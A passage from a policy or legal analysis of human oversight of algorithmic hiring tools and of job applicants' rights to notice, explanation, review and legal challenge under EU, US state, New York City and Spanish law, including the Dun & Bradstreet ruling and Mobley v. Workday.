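Some errors will escape any reviewer who looks at one case at a time, as the swapped formulas in OxRec did. Gaube and colleagues apply their layers of oversight to a hiring example, with one person at each layer. The software transcribes recorded video interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. It transcribes poor audio badly, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and these errors can lower the rating.

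- The hiring manager checks individual applicants for transcription errors and poor audio, and can ignore the rating and assess the person independently.
- A technician watches for changes across many applicants, such as falling ratings for one group, and can stop the evaluation software.
- A compliance officer judges whether the problems that others report are fairness issues, and can also stop the software and propose solutions.

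Each of them reports problems to the others. The Dutch draft has a simpler version, "team-in-the-loop", in which the people who decide cases work with colleagues who understand the algorithm. This is useful where no one person can master both subjects, but each person may assume somebody else is dealing with a problem. Gaube and colleagues found that risk when they filled in their hiring example, and concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions.

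Planting errors for the hiring manager to catch doesn't test the technician or the compliance officer, so each role needs its own test. An inspector could lower one group's ratings in a copy of past data and see whether the technician notices. To test the compliance officer, the inspector could trace a few real reports and measure how long each took to lead to a decision.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which four groups of three people from psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline grades.

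Afterwards they identified four needs: a clear understanding of their role and tasks, insight into what the AI can do and how it decides, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other overseers and with the AI. The groups then drew paper designs for a better screen. These are the preferences of 12 people grading tests and don't show which design would help reviewers catch more errors. A deployer could find out by running the same seeded-error test on the old screen and the new one.

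## Finding out that a system was used and why it decided as it did

An employer can test its reviewers because it holds the records and the system's outputs, but a rejected applicant has only an email. Before applicants can object to what the software did, they have to learn that it was used and how it affected the result. Most laws treat these as two separate rights. Under a right to *notice*, the organisation tells people that it uses a system, normally before the decision and without their asking. Under a right to an *explanation*, it tells them what the system contributed to their own case, though they often have to request this.

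### Notice before the decision

In each of these laws, the duty to notify people falls on the deployer, which for a job applicant is the employer.

| Rule | When the employer must give notice | Main gap for a job applicant |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | When it collects the data, or within a month if the data come from someone else | Details of the system are compulsory only for solely automated decisions |
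| EU AI Act, Article 26 | No fixed time; the duty starts on 2 December 2027 | The article requires no details about the system |
| Colorado | Before it uses the system | A general public notice is enough |
| California | When it collects the data, or earlier | No notice if a human was involved in the legal sense |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | At least ten business days before it uses the tool | Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their tool |
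| Spain, Royal Decree 723/2026 | Before the employment begins | Rejected applicants never become employees |

Under the GDPR, an employer must tell applicants why it is collecting their data and who will receive it. If the decision will be solely automated, the employer must also say so and give meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences. An employer that gets the data from elsewhere, such as a networking site, does not have to give this notice if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

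The employer therefore decides whether its recruiters do enough for the decision to count as human. If it thinks they do, it has no duty under these articles to describe the scoring in advance. Its privacy notice may say that it "may use automated tools" in recruitment, but an applicant who reads this still doesn't know whether a tool assessed their application.

Article 26 of the AI Act will close part of this gap because it also covers high-risk systems that only assist in a decision, so employers will have to notify applicants even when a recruiter makes the final choice. The Act's preamble suggests that the notice should mention the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. But the article doesn't set a deadline, so an employer could arguably wait until the rejection email to tell applicants.

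California's notice contains the most information. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it must cover the categories of personal information that affect the output, the kind of output, whether the output is the only factor in the decision, and what the human does. But few applicants may receive it, because employers do not have to send it if their recruiters count as involved in the decision. National Law Review's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* (2025) describes how the regulator narrowed the rules this way after complaints that they would cover ordinary business software.

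Colorado took the opposite approach, giving many people a notice with little detail. The Colorado General Assembly lets an employer comply by keeping a prominent public notice where people interact with it, such as a link on the application page. The notice must state that the employer has used or will use a covered system and explain how to get more information, but the employer doesn't have to provide the details until after a rejection.

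In Spain, a royal decree in force since 5 October 2026 requires employers to tell each employee in writing that automated systems exist. *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employers must also explain the systems' criteria and operating rules if the systems influence decisions on matters such as pay, hours, promotion or dismissal. Existing staff can ask for this information, and the employer must answer within 30 working days. For some other items, the employer can refer employees to the law or a collective agreement, but it must describe its algorithms in concrete terms.

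This is a strong right for people who already have a job. It gives nothing to applicants whom the software rejects, because the employer must give the information only to people it hires, before their employment begins. In Spain, rejected applicants' best option may be to ask the company's works council, if it has one, what algorithms the company uses. Works councils represent employees, and since 2021 Spanish law has entitled them to learn the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions or access to employment.

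### New York's missing notices

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to announce their hiring software, so it offers the best evidence of what such a requirement does. Local Law 144 covers tools that substantially assist or replace a human's discretion in hiring or promotion. Employers must tell candidates who live in the city that they will use such a tool and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. They must also publish a summary of a yearly bias audit.

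Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports (fewer than 5% of employers) and 13 notices (about 3%).

The other 95% may have complied with the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its recruiters have enough discretion that the tool falls outside the law's definition. The city also lets employers send the notice by post or email, which a search of websites would miss. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing notice is lawful. The absence of a notice therefore gives an applicant almost no evidence that a human did the screening.

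The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a report published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and it received two between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of them never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

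Two complaints in two years, in a city with millions of workers, are a poor measure of how well employers comply. People complain about a missing notice only if they know they should have received one, so an enforcement office that waits for complaints will hear mostly from those who found out some other way. The office could instead ask employers which tools they use, or ask providers for customer lists. Fines of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones are also low enough for a large employer to ignore, although they can add up because each missing notice counts as a separate violation.

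### What public registers reveal

A public register could help people who never received a notice. The AI Act creates an EU database in which providers must register high-risk systems before selling them. The public part will include each system's purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, and the countries where it is on the market. Public authorities must also register as users and include a summary of their fundamental rights assessment.

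Someone who applies for a job at a city council could therefore look up the council and find its CV-ranking software. Private employers do not have to register their use, so someone who applies to a private company could not find the software by looking up the company. They could look up the product itself, but they would first need to learn its name, perhaps from the web address of the application form.

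The database is least useful to suspects. Providers and authorities register systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. Even those entries omit the description of inputs and logic. This secrecy may be reasonable for a tool that detects money laundering, since criminals could adapt to it. It is harder to defend for a reoffending score based on age and past convictions, which the person scored cannot change. Systems that help judges research and interpret the law are registered in the public section.

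Registers also depend on officials filling them in. The British government has a public register of the algorithmic tools its departments use. In November 2024, *The Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had added an entry since the government announced that registration would become mandatory. Departments have since published entries, but an applicant who checked that autumn and found nothing could easily have concluded, wrongly, that no tool was used.

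### Asking for the data, then for the logic

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone in the EU can ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. The organisation has one month to answer, which it can extend by two months for complex requests. The first copy is free, and the person does not have to give a reason.

Article 15 contains two rights that applicants often confuse. One of them, the right to a copy of one's data, applies whether a person or an automated system made the decision. In 2017, the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam answers are the candidate's personal data, and a CV score or a recruiter's note is hard to distinguish from such comments. An applicant can therefore ask for the score and the note even if the employer says a human decided.

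The second right, in Article 15(1)(h), is to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decision-making. The employer's duty to provide this is clear only for solely automated decisions, so it may reply that it made no such decision. An applicant could sensibly ask for the score, rank, notes and logs first. If the logs show that nobody opened the CV, the applicant has a basis for demanding information about the logic too.

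Answers in practice have been disappointing. For *Explaining automated decision-making*, Dexe and colleagues (2022) recruited insurance customers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden to ask 26 insurers how they set premiums. Many answers had gaps, and differences between the GDPR's language versions may explain some of them. For *Shattering One-Way Mirrors*, Ausloos and Dewitte (2018) sent access requests to about 60 online services under the EU law that preceded the GDPR and also found serious shortcomings. Employers' answers are probably no better, because insurers and websites want to keep their customers, while an employer has less to lose by giving a rejected applicant a poor answer.

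### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice decided what counts as a proper explanation of an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached the assessment, and the Austrian authorities found its answer inadequate. When CK tried to have that finding enforced, the city of Vienna refused, saying the company had already explained enough.

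The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested that a company might comply by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

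In hiring, for example, suppose the applicant ranked 101st scored 73 and the last person on the shortlist scored 74. The employer could write, "The system recorded four months of relevant experience. With twelve months, you would have scored 79." An applicant with three years of experience would see at once that something had gone wrong.

But the employer could also truthfully write that a degree in a different subject would have raised the score to 75. Several changes might each have put the applicant on the shortlist, and the employer chooses which to mention. If living in another postcode would have added two points, an employer worried about a discrimination claim would rather mention experience. The Court's reference to the principles *actually applied* is a good argument against selective answers, but to use it an applicant would need to know that the postcode affected the score.

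Some scores also have no stable reason. Privacy International found that identical CVs received different scores on the two hiring platforms it tested. If the same CV would score 71 on one run and 76 on the next, an applicant who misses a cut-off of 74 does so partly by chance. An employer that ran the software only once would not know this, and its explanation would make the result look more reasoned than it was.

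The ruling also covers trade secrets, which companies often cite when they refuse to explain a score. Austrian law normally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled that a country cannot decide the matter in advance. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's right. A neutral body therefore sees the disputed material, though the applicant has to file a complaint and wait.

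### Whether Article 86 already applies

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a further right to an explanation, which applies to most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. When a deployer bases a decision on such a system's output, the affected person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

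The right in Article 86 helps people whom the GDPR leaves out. If a recruiter read an applicant's CV alongside a score of 41, the applicant may have no right to the logic under Article 15, but could use Article 86 because the recruiter relied on the output. The employer would then have to explain both the decision and the software. However, Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer, and EU or national law can make exceptions. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it adds little for applicants who can use Article 15(1)(h).

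It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in a separate section on remedies, which the general start date covers, so formally it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the right it grants covers only decisions that involved a high-risk system. If no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, as the Council of the EU's slides indicate, nobody can use the right before 2 December 2027.

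An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that CV-ranking software is on that list today. This argument is reasonable but would probably fail, because the article requires the system to be high-risk as well as listed. It would also be odd to make employers explain decisions while the duties that would give them the documentation to do so are on hold. An applicant in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR and cite Article 86 as a second ground.

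### Explanations in Colorado and California

In Colorado, if a covered system materially influences a rejection, the employer must send the applicant a disclosure within 30 days, even if the applicant doesn't ask for one. The disclosure must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, set out the applicant's rights, and explain how to get more information. The additional information includes the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. Staney, citing rules the attorney general adopted in November 2026, reports that the employer must provide it within 15 days of a request.

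An employer could meet the basic requirement with a few vague sentences, so the attorney general's office tried to define a good disclosure. Its first attempt, the Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft of the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, required specific principal reasons and ruled out references to "internal standards or policies". An employer had to disclose any score it used and, if it used a kill question, identify the answer that caused the automatic rejection. If the system had inferred something, such as an applicant's socioeconomic status from their address and past jobs, the employer had to name the inference and the data behind it.

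Under the same draft, an employer that could not accurately explain the system's influence was in breach. This standard is hard to meet with software built on a language model, because even the model's developer may not be able to give the reasons. It would have given employers a good reason to buy systems they could explain. The August draft required immediate answers online and allowed ten business days for answers by post or email. Staney reports different response times, so the draft's other details may also differ from the adopted rules.

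Crenshaw objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce when the October draft still required employers to name each source of data, including those behind a data broker. Employers often don't know where their supplier's supplier got a record, and Crenshaw argued that naming categories of sources should be enough. But a category such as "public records" is nearly useless to an applicant with an error in their file, who needs to know which court or database to write to. As a fallback, Crenshaw suggested requiring employers to name at least the company that supplied the data directly, which would give the applicant a place to start.

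Crenshaw also objected to handing over final scores and ranks on request, because people could use them to work out how a model functions. This is unlikely with one applicant's score, but more realistic if hundreds of applicants combine their scores and CVs. However, outsiders would need the same combined data to discover that a system marks down older people.

Colorado employers do not have to reveal trade secrets, but they must tell the applicant that they are withholding information. No authority automatically examines a trade secret claim, as one does in the EU. The disclosure also depends on what the developer has told the employer, so a secretive developer can leave both the employer and the applicant uninformed.

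In California, the applicant has to ask for an explanation. Zweifel-Keegan lists what the business must then provide: its specific purpose in using the system, how the system processed the person's information (including the parameters and the output), the outcome, and how the business used the output. Businesses generally have 45 days to answer and can extend this once by another 45 days. An applicant would learn their actual score, which is better than a general description, but only if the decision had no human involvement as the law defines it.

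### Police, prisons and courts

These rights do little to help suspects or prisoners. The EU's separate directive on criminal justice data requires the police to publish general information about how they process data. Article 26 of the AI Act refers back to that directive instead of giving suspects the notice that job applicants will receive.

A suspect can ask the police for a copy of their data, but the directive's list of what the police must provide does not include the logic of automated decisions. National law can also let the police refuse all or part of a request in order to protect an investigation, public security or other people's rights. The police must normally give written reasons for refusing, but they can leave them out if giving them would defeat the purpose of the refusal. The directive sets no fixed deadline for answering.

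A person who gets a refusal can instead ask the data protection authority to check the data. The authority may reply only that it has carried out the necessary checks. In November 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in a Belgian case, that people must be able to challenge such a reply in court. This right is a safeguard, but someone who doesn't know whether the police searched for their face would have little idea what to argue.

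People often learn about these systems by accident. Choudhury, whom Thames Valley Police arrested after a face match, learned about the system only by complaining. The victims of domestic violence who spoke to The New York Times rarely knew that an algorithm had assessed their risk, although they had answered the questions it used. Secrecy did not protect an investigation in these cases, and a victim who knew she had been rated low risk might have told the police what they had missed.

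Defendants can get more information than suspects because, once prosecutors bring charges, the rules of criminal procedure govern what the defence can see. The defendant with a risk score of 7 may therefore find the score in the court file. Someone stopped and released by police, or a prisoner refused leave by staff, has no trial in which to ask for such information.

### What a rejected applicant can check

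Specific explanations give people more to contest than vague ones. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's draft rules, illustrates this in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. An applicant has nothing to investigate if the employer writes that it considered "employment information". But if the employer writes that the system recorded four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, the applicant can question the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or the conclusion it drew.

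With a good explanation, the applicant in 101st place can check several things without any technical knowledge:

- *Wrong data.* The software recorded four months of experience, but the CV lists three years. This kind of error is probably the easiest to prove, because the applicant has the documents.
- *Missing data.* The system found no professional licence because the applicant put it in a cover letter that the software never read.
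- *A misapplied criterion.* The advertisement asked for twelve months in any customer-facing job, but the system counted only jobs with "sales" in the title.
- *A wrong criterion.* The system lowered the score for a career break or a postcode that has nothing to do with the work. The applicant may also have grounds to suspect discrimination.

An applicant who finds an error cannot always have it corrected. In Colorado, according to Zweifel-Keegan, people can correct false personal data but not opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant could use this right to have the four months changed to three years, but not to have the 73 changed to 79.

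Even an honest explanation leaves other problems hidden. An applicant may learn that a recruiter reviewed the application, but not whether the review took ten minutes or ten seconds. An applicant told that experience was worth six points still cannot tell whether people with more experience do the job better. Most importantly, the explanation covers only one person, so it cannot show whether the system treated others differently.

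Comparing explanations with other rejected applicants is of limited help in detecting discrimination. Suppose 30 of the 900 people who missed the shortlist share their explanations, and 20 of them are over 50. This could reflect age discrimination, but a ranking that ignored age would produce about the same result if two-thirds of all 1,000 applicants were over 50. To tell which, the group would need to know the ages of everyone who applied and of the 100 who were shortlisted, and its members have no right to other people's data.

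The EU Court of Justice faced a similar problem in 2012, before most hiring software existed. Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer in Germany, applied twice for the same job and was rejected both times without an interview. The Court held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, but that a company's refusal to disclose any information could count as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. An applicant who gets a vague answer about a score therefore has reason to keep that answer.

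Colorado's August draft would have allowed, but not required, employers to disclose comparative figures, such as the five most common outputs in the past year and the percentage of people who received each. From those figures, an applicant could see how a score of 73 compares with everyone else's, but not whether older applicants tend to score lower.

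## Contesting a rejected job application

Suppose the applicant in 101st place gets a good explanation and notices that the software recorded four months of relevant experience instead of the three years listed on the CV. The applicant can ask the employer to correct the data, ask for a person to review the decision, complain to a regulator, or sue.

| Route | What the applicant must show | How long it takes | What the applicant can win |
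|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting data | A recorded fact is wrong | One to three months in the EU | An accurate record |
| Human review | EU: the decision was solely automated. Colorado: the output materially influenced it | One to three months in the EU, 45 to 90 days in California | A new decision |
| Complaint to a regulator | A likely breach of the law | Months or years | An order or fine against the employer |
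| Discrimination lawsuit | Unequal treatment, or a practice with unequal effects | Often years | Money, a change of practice, occasionally a job |

Applicants who try these routes one after another can miss a deadline. In Germany, a rejected applicant normally has two months to claim compensation for discrimination, but an employer can take up to three months to answer a complex request for data. American applicants usually have 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination.

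### Correcting the record

Under the GDPR, rejected applicants can have inaccurate personal data corrected whether a person or a program made the decision. They need only the documents that prove the error. The employer must also tell anyone it sent the data to, such as the software provider, about the correction, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

But the employer can correct the figure in its file from four months to three years and leave the rejection in place. The applicant can argue that the score is now inaccurate too, because the software based it on a false number. In its 2017 ruling on exam scripts, the EU Court of Justice said that candidates cannot use this right to fix wrong answers, but could use it if someone had mixed up their scripts. By the same reasoning, an applicant could correct the software's misreading of a CV, but could not improve a weak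 CV after the deadline.

While the employer checks a disputed fact, the applicant can also demand that it stop using the data. This is of limited use, because the demand covers only the applicant's own file and the employer can keep interviewing other candidates.

### Human review under the GDPR

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people subject to a solely automated decision the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. These rights apply when the employer justifies the automation as necessary for a contract or relies on the person's explicit consent. If a law authorises the automation instead, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

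Under the EU guidelines on Article 22, the reviewer should consider anything the person adds. In the example, a recruiter would open the CV, read the applicant's objection and decide again whether to shortlist them. Rerunning the software and confirming the score would not be enough.

An employer owes none of this if a human made the decision. The rationale is that an applicant whom a person has already judged does not need the law to require human review. That is sensible up to a point, but recruiters also misread CVs, and the GDPR gives the applicants they reject no appeal.

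The rule works badly for an applicant whom a recruiter rejected based only on the score. The employer can reply that a recruiter made the decision, and the request goes no further unless a regulator or court examines the logs.

Employers also have a reason to avoid openly granting a review under Article 22(3), because doing so would suggest that the rejection was solely automated. Such a rejection is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. An employer might prefer to offer an informal "second look", which could still help the applicant but doesn't guarantee who will do the review or what they will read.

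The AI Act will not fill this gap, because it doesn't entitle people to a new decision. It gives them a right to an explanation and lets them complain to the authority that supervises AI products. The UK requires safeguards similar to those in Article 22(3) of the GDPR, again only for solely automated decisions.

### Review on request in Colorado

Colorado's law reaches more applicants, because it applies when a system materially influenced the rejection, even if a recruiter made the final choice. The Colorado General Assembly gives these applicants an opportunity for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The employer chooses the reviewer, who must:

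- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- have training in how to conduct the review
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, types of input and main factors

This list is more demanding than the GDPR's bare "human intervention", but it does not require the reviewer to be a different person from the one who made the decision. The recruiter who rejected the applicant could also conduct the review, and people tend to defend their own decisions. The act also does not forbid the reviewer to use AI, but a reviewer who read only an AI summary of the CV would probably fail the test, since the primary evidence is the CV itself.

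The largest weakness is that employers must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act doesn't define. Employers have to review only the rejected applicants who ask, though some might argue that they reject too many people to review them all. If an employer rejected 900 applicants, 3% asked for review and each review took ten minutes, the 27 reviews would take four and a half hours. A company that can afford ranking software would find it hard to argue that this is commercially unreasonable.

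The act sets no deadline for the review and leaves the attorney general to clarify the requirements through rules. It requires employers to keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years after they are made, much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. In the comment that Contestability published on the draft rules, Thornhill also asked for records made at the time of the review that show what the reviewer considered. Without them, an employer could claim afterwards that the review was careful, and nobody could check.

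### California's appeal and its exception

California's rules give people a right to opt out of automated decision-making for significant decisions, including hiring. But an employer does not have to offer the opt-out if applicants can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output and must consider the information the applicant sends. The employer must confirm receipt of the appeal within ten business days and normally answer within 45 days, though it can extend that deadline once by another 45 days.

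Many applicants will get neither the opt-out nor the appeal, because the rules make an exception for hiring tools that serve solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, work for that purpose, and do not unlawfully discriminate. Most employers would probably say their CV-ranking software meets these conditions.

An applicant could challenge that description. Software that predicts how long someone will stay in a job arguably measures something other than ability, and software that reads three years as four months may not work for its purpose. But one misread CV doesn't show that a tool fails in general, and an applicant rarely has evidence of more than one. California's rules cover only decisions made without human involvement, so an employer may also avoid them if a person was involved.

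The state legislature tried to go further with the No Robo Bosses Act, which covered hiring as well as promotion, discipline and dismissal, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2025. According to the trade publication HR Dive, Newsom objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses using innocuous tools.

The legislature passed a narrower version, SB 947, in August 2026. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes a ban on relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers. Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the bill, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026). If signed, it would help people who already have jobs, but it would give rejected applicants no right to review.

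### When someone else has the job

The main objection to individual review is that it comes too late. Colorado gives employers 30 days after a rejection to tell the applicant what part the software played. By the time the applicant has requested a review and the employer has completed it, someone else may have started the job. The employer will not dismiss that person, so even an applicant whose challenge succeeds gets only an admission that the rejection was wrong.

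This objection is strong when there is one vacancy, but weaker for employers that recruit continuously, such as call centres, or that fill many places at once. The company in the ICO's example, with 100 apprentice and graduate places, could interview one more person without taking a place from anyone.

Supporters of review can also reply that complaints change employers' practice. If the software misread a common date format, for example, the same fault may have lowered the scores of 40 other applicants who never complained. An employer that traced the cause could rescore all of them, but none of the review rights described here clearly obliges it to look beyond the complainant's file.

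There is little evidence for this reply. Uber stopped the practices that led to its Dutch fine, but a regulator was acting on complaints that many people made together, so the case doesn't show that employers learn from single requests for review.

Nobody appears to publish figures on how many rejected applicants request a review or how often the decision changes. Even with such figures, the success rate among reviewed cases could not be applied to all rejected applicants, because those who request a review have probably noticed something wrong. If nine of 900 rejected applicants asked for a review and three succeeded, it would not follow that the employer had wrongly rejected 300 people. The number of requests would also depend on how many applicants knew that the employer had used software.

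An employer could avoid much of the timing problem by sending rejections and explanations as soon as the software has ranked the applicants, then waiting a week before choosing whom to interview. Anyone whose challenge succeeded could still join the shortlist. Thornhill asked Colorado for a similar measure, proposing protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending. The employer may lose good candidates to other offers during that week, but the delay would make review useful to the person who asks for it.

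### Complaining to a regulator

A complaint to a data protection authority is free, and the applicant does not have to prove everything in advance. The authority can demand the logs and find out whether a recruiter opened the CV. It must tell the applicant about progress or the outcome within three months, but it has no fixed deadline for a decision. It can fine the employer or order it to comply, but it cannot award the applicant compensation. To get compensation, the applicant has to go to court and prove that the breach caused harm.

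Complaints about hiring software may soon get more attention. On 11 November 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its joint enforcement action for 2027. National authorities will examine tools that screen candidates, focusing on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access.

This could establish whether anybody really reviewed the applications, which individual applicants struggle to find out. An authority that compared logs from several employers could also show what normal practice looks like. An employer that reviewed 100 applications an hour would find that harder to defend if other employers managed 20. But participation is voluntary, so applicants in countries whose authorities don't take part may notice no difference. The start date is given only as "in the course of 2027".

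In Colorado, an applicant who receives a careless review, or none, can report it to the attorney general but cannot sue under the act. The attorney general must usually give the employer 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, unless a fix is impossible or the employer broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the 2026–27 financial year, the legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for this work, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. A court has paused enforcement, but even after the pause ends, this is very little funding for overseeing all the employers, lenders, insurers and landlords the act covers.

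From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on lawsuits filed and chances given to fix violations. Those reports will not show how many applicants asked for a review or got one. In California, too, applicants depend on public enforcement by the state's privacy agency and attorney general.

### What a discrimination claim must show

People can sue for discrimination whether a human, a program or both rejected them. The most relevant doctrine for software is *disparate impact*, under which a neutral practice with unequal effects can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. In an American race or sex case, the argument has three steps:

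1. The applicants identify a practice, such as a ranking, and show that it disadvantages their group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would serve its needs with less unequal effects.

Age claims are harder to win because the employer only needs to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have also held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring age claims based on disparate impact.

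Remedies for discrimination can go further than those for a faulty review. An American court can order an employer to pay lost wages, change the practice or even hire the applicant. German law expressly gives a victim of discrimination no right to the job, and it caps compensation for the discrimination itself at three months' pay if the applicant would not have been hired anyway.

Few applicants sue over hiring software. Experts say this is because such cases are complex and many applicants do not know when employers use AI, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

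### Mobley v. Workday: suing the supplier

Someone who applies to 100 employers and is rejected by all of them may suspect the software those employers share. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies recruitment software to many large employers. He alleges that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability, and other applicants have since joined the lawsuit.

Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer, so the first dispute was whether discrimination law covered it. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing supported the claim that it recruited candidates. But according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly handed it part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing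 candidates. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC had supported this theory, and that the judge wanted to avoid a loophole in liability.

In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin also let claims under California law proceed, including those of people who neither live in California nor applied for jobs there. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designed and ran the screening from its California headquarters. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by lawyers who defend employers, explains that under the state's law an agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination.

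In the same ruling, the judge allowed a claim that the software picks up signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, to proceed. Workday had challenged only whether the plaintiff could add that claim, so the ruling does not establish that the theory is sound. More generally, the judge has decided that Workday could be liable if the allegations are true, but nobody has yet proved them. Workday says its tools assess only qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

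The next dispute is whether applicants can sue together. On 16 May 2025 the court provisionally allowed a *collective action* over age discrimination, which applicants must opt in to. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) describes a group believed to include millions of applicants. More than 15,000 joined by the 7 March 2026 deadline, according to Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks' *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026). If only one million people were eligible, about 1.5% joined. The plaintiffs also want *class actions* over race, sex, age and disability, which would include everyone who fits the class definition unless they opt out.

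Workday opposed both on 10 November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. To belong to the age collective, people must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday argues there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It also argues that each employer decides whether to switch on the three disputed features and makes its own hiring decisions, so a court would have to judge Workday's role job by job.

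Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. A rejection therefore does not prove that AI was involved. But the matching outcomes are not evidence that the features had no effect, because most applications fail with or without software. If a feature cut older applicants' chances from 4% to 2%, nearly all of them would still be unsuccessful at both groups of employers. Only comparing success rates would reveal the difference, and according to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages.

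The hearing on both questions is set for 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. If Workday wins, applicants could still sue individually, but few could afford to. If the plaintiffs win, they will still have to prove discrimination.

Colorado has settled part of the question of who is liable under its own discrimination law. Under its act, both the software's developer and the employer may be liable, and courts must divide the fault between them. A developer is liable only if the employer used the system as the developer intended, documented or agreed. Contracts cannot shift liability for one company's discrimination to the other, so an employer can't protect itself simply by having the developer promise to pay.

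### Washington's retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies have become much less likely to help with such claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give disparate impact cases low priority, and the EEOC later told its staff to close charges based only on disparate impact. Mills reports that the Justice Department argued in a memorandum of 9 June 2026 that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact conflict with Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

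The memorandum does not repeal the disparate impact doctrine, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, and courts do not have to accept the department's reading. According to Mills, 14 state attorneys general replied on 17 September that the doctrine remains valid under state and federal law. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that California's regulators likewise say existing discrimination law applies to automated hiring.

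An applicant can therefore still sue, but is unlikely to have a federal investigator collect the evidence first. That help matters more in cases about software than in most discrimination cases, because the applicant cannot see how the system treated anyone else. In practice, such cases fall to state agencies and to lawyers willing to pay for years of litigation.

### Kistler v. Eightfold: a right to see the score first

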